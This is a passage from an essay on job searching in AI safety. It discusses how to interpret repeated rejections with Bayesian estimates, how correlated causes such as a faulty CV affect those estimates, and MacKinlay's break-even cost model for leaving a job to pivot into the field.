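Employers have less reason to be confident in their rejections than in their hires, because they mostly see how the people they hired turned out. Richards says that GiveWell uses data on staff performance to check how well it judged candidates in past hiring rounds. This can reveal which hires GiveWell overrated, but not which rejected applicants it underrated.

Medical schools have the same difficulty. *The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission* found that students with high interview ratings at admission tended to get high ratings for their sixth-year hospital work. The study left out everyone the school had rejected, some of whom might also have earned high ratings. The researchers thought that few of them would have agreed to take part, given their disappointment.

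An AI safety employer could keep the scores of everyone it rejected and, three years later, ask judges who hadn't seen the scores to rate those applicants' work. If many low scorers were doing excellent work of the same type, the employer would know that its process had missed them. Comparing them with its own staff would be less clear, because the staff would have had training and mentors that the rejected applicants lacked. Rejected applicants who found similar jobs would also be an unusually good group, since another employer had picked them.

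Admitting a few applicants at random from across the range of scores would avoid most of these problems, because low and high scorers would get the same job and support. An employer with one post to fill would give up a lot by doing this. A fellowship like MATS, which makes more than a hundred offers at a time, could try it with a handful of places.

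## When repeated rejections should change a plan

Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, so applicants have to decide from their own results when to stop. Advisors and recruiters have suggested several rules of thumb, which differ in what applicants should count.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez says that someone who applies for 20 jobs they thought they had a decent shot at, and doesn't get very far with any of them, might reasonably give up on that type of role. Lawsen agrees, but would only give up on moving into it "right now". He adds that the number depends on the field, so 20 applications might be far too few, or ten might be enough to start drawing conclusions.

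Lawsen uses a pyramid to check progress before reaching 20 applications. Someone looking for work should pass the first stage in a decent share of cases, but less than half, and should then pass fewer than half of the later stages too. Suppose a person passes 40% of the time at each of four stages. Out of 20 applications, about eight get past the first stage, three past the second and one past the third. These pass rates fit Lawsen's pyramid, but the person still has about a 60% chance of getting no offer.

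The pyramid mainly shows whether someone is applying for jobs at the right level. A person who fails every first screen can restore the pyramid by applying for easier jobs, but will learn little from this about their fit for the harder ones. Lawsen says the advice applies less to people who already have a job that suits them and only occasionally apply for something ambitious.

In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Michael Aird and Akash say that a single rejection is only a small amount of data, but that lots of rejections for one type of role eventually become decent evidence. They don't say how many count as "lots". They suggest applying for about 20 things a year when looking for work and about five when not, but admit that both figures are "pretty made up".

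Dee Kathuria, the Open Philanthropy recruiter, would pivot or give up after about 100 hours without any positive signal. How many rejections that means depends on how the hours are spent. Aird and Akash say a first application often takes 30 to 120 minutes, so 100 hours spent only on first applications would mean 50 to 200 rejections, far more than Rodriguez's 20. Someone who spends most of the time preparing could reach 100 hours after a handful of rejections. The applicant who spent 61 hours on three applications was more than halfway to Kathuria's limit, but had also reached a two-day trial, which is a positive signal.

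According to a 2025 post, even thirty rejections are very weak evidence about a person's ability to have an impact. This is compatible with the other rules, which concern fit for one type of role rather than the ability to do good at all.

### What a run of rejections does to the estimate

The invented applicant from earlier started with a 30% chance of being a strong fit. Strong fits had a 4% chance of an offer from each application and weak fits had a 0.5% chance. If rejections are independent, each one multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio. After 20 rejections at unknown stages:

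new odds = 0.43 × (0.96 / 0.995)^20 = 0.21, or about 17%

That is a substantial drop, but it doesn't prove poor fit, because someone who is a strong fit would still get 20 rejections in a row about 44% of the time. Rodriguez's condition that the person didn't get very far therefore matters a lot. The next table shows how the same 30% estimate changes if every rejection came at the first screen. All the pass rates are invented.

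| Strong fits who pass the screen | Weak fits who pass | Estimate after 5 first-screen rejections | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 20% | 18% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 13% |

After five such rejections, Lawsen would have someone check the CV and then keep applying. Five is too few to reconsider the plan if screens work as in the second or third row; at the second row's rates, it would take 16 to bring the estimate below 5%. At the first row's rates, it would take only four, so the person should already be reconsidering. Nobody has published separate pass rates for strong and weak fits, but Neel Nanda's complaint that CV screening is very noisy suggests that the first row overstates how well employers screen. Lawsen's advice depends on screening being noisy, and an applicant who mostly sees obviously capable people pass a screen has some reason to doubt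 that it is.

These calculations also assume that the rejections are independent, and they often aren't. Applications are correlated when their outcomes share a cause, such as the same CV. Take the first row again, but add a 10% chance that the CV has a fault that makes it fail every screen, however good the applicant is. A strong fit now fails five screens in a row with probability:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50^5 = 12.8%

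For a weak fit, the same sum gives 49.9%. The likelihood ratio is 0.26, so the estimate falls from 30% to about 10% instead of 3%.

The five rejections also raise the chance of a faulty CV from 10% to about 26%. If a friend finds the fault, the rejections no longer count against the applicant, and the estimate of fit returns to 30%. If a careful friend finds nothing, the estimate of fit drops to 3%. A few minutes of a friend's time can therefore be far more informative than a sixth application with the same CV. This supports Lawsen's first piece of advice better than his second.

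After 20 first-screen rejections, this applicant's estimate of fit would be about 24%, higher than after five. Even weak fits pass this screen 15% of the time, so 20 rejections in a row would be surprising for anyone with a sound CV. At that point, the chance that the CV is at fault is about 80%. A long unbroken run of early rejections is therefore a reason to look for a shared cause before concluding anything about fit.

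The shared cause of the rejections may be a missing skill, in which case they count against the person's present fit. It may also have little to do with fit. Under *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a commenter with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had said former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly make decisions under great uncertainty. If many employers share the prejudice against former government employees, rejections based on it are poor evidence about the commenter's fit, but the next employer may well reject the commenter for the same reason. A visa problem has the same effect. In either case, the applicant can be right to remain confident in their ability and still expect the next 20 applications to fail.

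People can get around this by looking for evidence of fit outside hiring processes. Lawsen mentions a test for people considering biosecurity careers, in which they spend ten hours over a weekend summarizing some part of the field and then send the summary to people who can say whether it is nonsense. The writer also learns whether they could stand to do this every week. Rodriguez points out that such tests can also mislead, since someone who struggles to stay motivated alone might do fine with a manager.

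### When continuing is worth the cost

Whether to keep applying depends on how much the applicant could lose, as well as on the estimate of fit. A student who spends an hour on an application loses little if it fails, while someone who has left a well-paid job to search full time may lose thousands of dollars a month.

Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, models the second case in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025). His example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s who donates about 10% of her income and has saved enough to spend six months without pay looking for an AI safety job. The model measures everything in dollars, including the value she places on her impact.

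If Alice gets a job, she receives some yearly gain over her old life, counting pay, donations and impact. She discounts later years, partly because advanced AI may arrive soon and leave less time for the work to matter. A constant yearly gain is worth the gain divided by the discount rate, so a gain of $20,000 a year at a discount rate of one-third is worth $60,000 today. Each year of searching brings a certain number of applications, each with some chance of winning that sum. The search pays as long as the expected winnings per year exceed what a year of searching costs. Rearranging gives the lowest chance of success per application at which she breaks even:

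break-even chance = (yearly cost of searching × discount rate) / (applications per year × yearly gain)

Six months of searching costs Alice $25,000, a rate of $50,000 a year. In MacKinlay's example, multiplying that yearly rate by the discount rate and dividing by the number of applications gives about $690. Her break-even chance is $690 divided by the yearly gain from the new job. That gain is the yearly value of her impact minus the $78,000 a year she would lose in pay and donations.

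| Value she places on a year of her work | Yearly gain | Break-even chance per application |
|---|---|---|
| $148,000 | $70,000 | 1% |
| $98,000 | $20,000 | 3.5% |
| $83,000 | $5,000 | 14% |

The values in the table's first column are illustrative. If she values the work at $78,000 or less, no chance of success is high enough. MacKinlay warns that the result is very sensitive to such estimates. Lowering the value from $98,000 to $83,000 quadruples the chance she needs, and hardly anyone could estimate the value of a year of AI safety research to within $15,000.

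In the model, a gamble can also be reasonable even if it will probably fail. If Alice sends 12 applications and each has a 3.5% chance of success, she has about a 35% chance of at least one offer. She would break even on average, although she would fail about two times in three. This assumes that the applications are independent, which MacKinlay calls optimistic. If one shared cause decided all 12 outcomes, her chance of any offer would be only 3.5%. The true figure is somewhere between, so correlation makes the gamble worse than the formula implies.

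In the model, the break-even chance doesn't depend on how long Alice can afford to search, since her chance of success is the same for every application. A real applicant's estimate of that chance should fall with each rejection. The applicant who starts with a 30% chance of being a strong fit has about a 1.55% chance of an offer from the first application:

0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 1.55%

After 20 rejections the estimate of fit is 17%, and the chance of an offer from the next application is about 1.1%. Someone who needs a 1.3% chance of an offer per application to break even should start searching but stop after about ten rejections, while someone who needs 1% should stop after 27. Two people with the same record and the same view of their fit can therefore be right to stop at different times. Rodriguez's figure of 20 falls between these two stopping points only because of the numbers chosen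 here.

Even a single rejection can settle whether to quit a job. MacKinlay advises anyone who doesn't get a career-change grant from Open Philanthropy not to quit. He treats the refusal partly as evidence about the applicant's prospects. But the grant would also have paid for much of the job search, so a refusal can make quitting a bad idea even for someone whose estimate of their fit has barely changed.

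### Why the spread of talent matters

In the model so far, Alice's contribution is everything she does in the new job. But if she hadn't applied, the employer would probably have hired someone else, so her real contribution is the difference between what she does and what that person would have done. This difference depends on how much applicants vary.

MacKinlay first assumes that talent follows an exponential distribution, in which very good applicants are rare but not vastly better than the next ones. Suppose there are K jobs and N applicants, and employers always choose the best. One more applicant adds about K/N times the average applicant's impact to the field and has about a K/N chance of getting a job, so a successful applicant adds, on average, only the average applicant's impact. This holds however large the pool is, because the person they displace also gets better as the pool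 grows. With Alice's pay cut, the pivot therefore loses money in this case at any pool size.

MacKinlay then tries a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people would achieve many times more than almost everyone else. The gap between the person hired and the person displaced then grows with the applicant pool, and even a large pay cut can be worthwhile. He says nobody has measured which distribution is closer to the truth. He thinks someone like Alice should usually keep her job and donate unless talent is very heavy-tailed.

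80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives some support to the heavy-tailed view. It says that only a small fraction of applicants for some AI safety jobs have what employers want, that those people tend to get several offers each, and that there is often a significant gap between the best and second-best candidates. This makes applying more valuable for anyone who might be in that small group, but it also makes repeated rejections stronger evidence that they aren't, and so a reason to stop sooner. If people in the group had a 25% chance of an offer per application and everyone else had 0.5%, ten rejections would reduce a 30% estimate of being in the group to about 2.5%. Few applicants should start with an estimate as high as 30%.

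MacKinlay also argues that too many people may be applying. Organisations that encourage applications don't bear the losses when applicants fail. The field loses the $18,000 a year that Alice stops donating, while one more application costs her only $690 in the model's terms, so she has reason to keep applying long after her search has stopped benefiting the field. In one heavy-tailed version of the model, the field does best with about 30,000 applicants, but more than 400,000 people would find it worth applying.

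This part of the argument is weak because it compares the cost of one application with a full year of lost donations. Over a six-month search, Alice would give up about $9,000 in donations and bear $25,000 in costs overall. On that basis, her own reason to stop is stronger than the field's reason to want her to stop. The model's claim that advisors underrate the costs of failure may still be right, since they see few of those costs. MacKinlay asks employers to publish how many applicants pass each stage and asks advisory organisations to check their predictions about candidates against what happened. Either would help applicants estimate their chances, whether or not the field has too many applicants.

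### Cheaper searches and costlier ones

MacKinlay accepts that the problem is less serious early in a career, when people give up less pay and fewer donations. Much of the cost comes from searching without a job, so he recommends applying for a few roles before quitting. A year of searching then takes little more than some evenings and weekends, which lowers the chance of success needed to break even. Lawsen advises people who don't feel secure or have nothing to fall back on to fix that before trying something ambitious. When Rodriguez tried podcast hosting, she knew she could probably edit or research interviews if it went badly.

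The formula also omits the benefits of applications that fail. According to Aird and Akash, work tests show applicants what the work involves and whether they enjoy it, and can improve their skills. Employers may also recommend unsuccessful applicants elsewhere. Someone who hires at Open Philanthropy replied that they regularly search past applicants when helping other organisations fill jobs. One unsuccessful applicant got a think tank post this way, which soon led to a very influential role in the White House. These benefits come mostly from the first several applications and from the later stages. Applicants learn much less from a thirtieth application that ends at the first screen, and Aird and Akash think 50 applications a year is probably too many.

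In 2019 Aird applied for about 20 roles of many different types and got two offers, both for jobs he hadn't expected to suit him. One organisation changed the job to fit him. The job he took helped him move towards the work he had originally wanted, and some organisations that had quickly rejected him later asked him to apply for more senior roles. His 18 or so other applications were spread over so many types of role that the rejections were weak evidence about his fit for any one type. If he had sent all 20 applications to the type he thought he was best at, he might have got 20 rejections and much better evidence that he should try something else.

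Other people spend far more time searching before they make progress. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) describes a late-career move towards reducing existential risk, especially from AI. One reader of a later update hoped the writer would soon find a full-time role or start an organisation. Another reader, aged 57, had never heard of effective altruism a year earlier and now spent all their time studying, meeting people and looking for a job in the field. At 40 hours a week, that reader would reach Kathuria's 100 hours in under three weeks, probably before many employers had replied.
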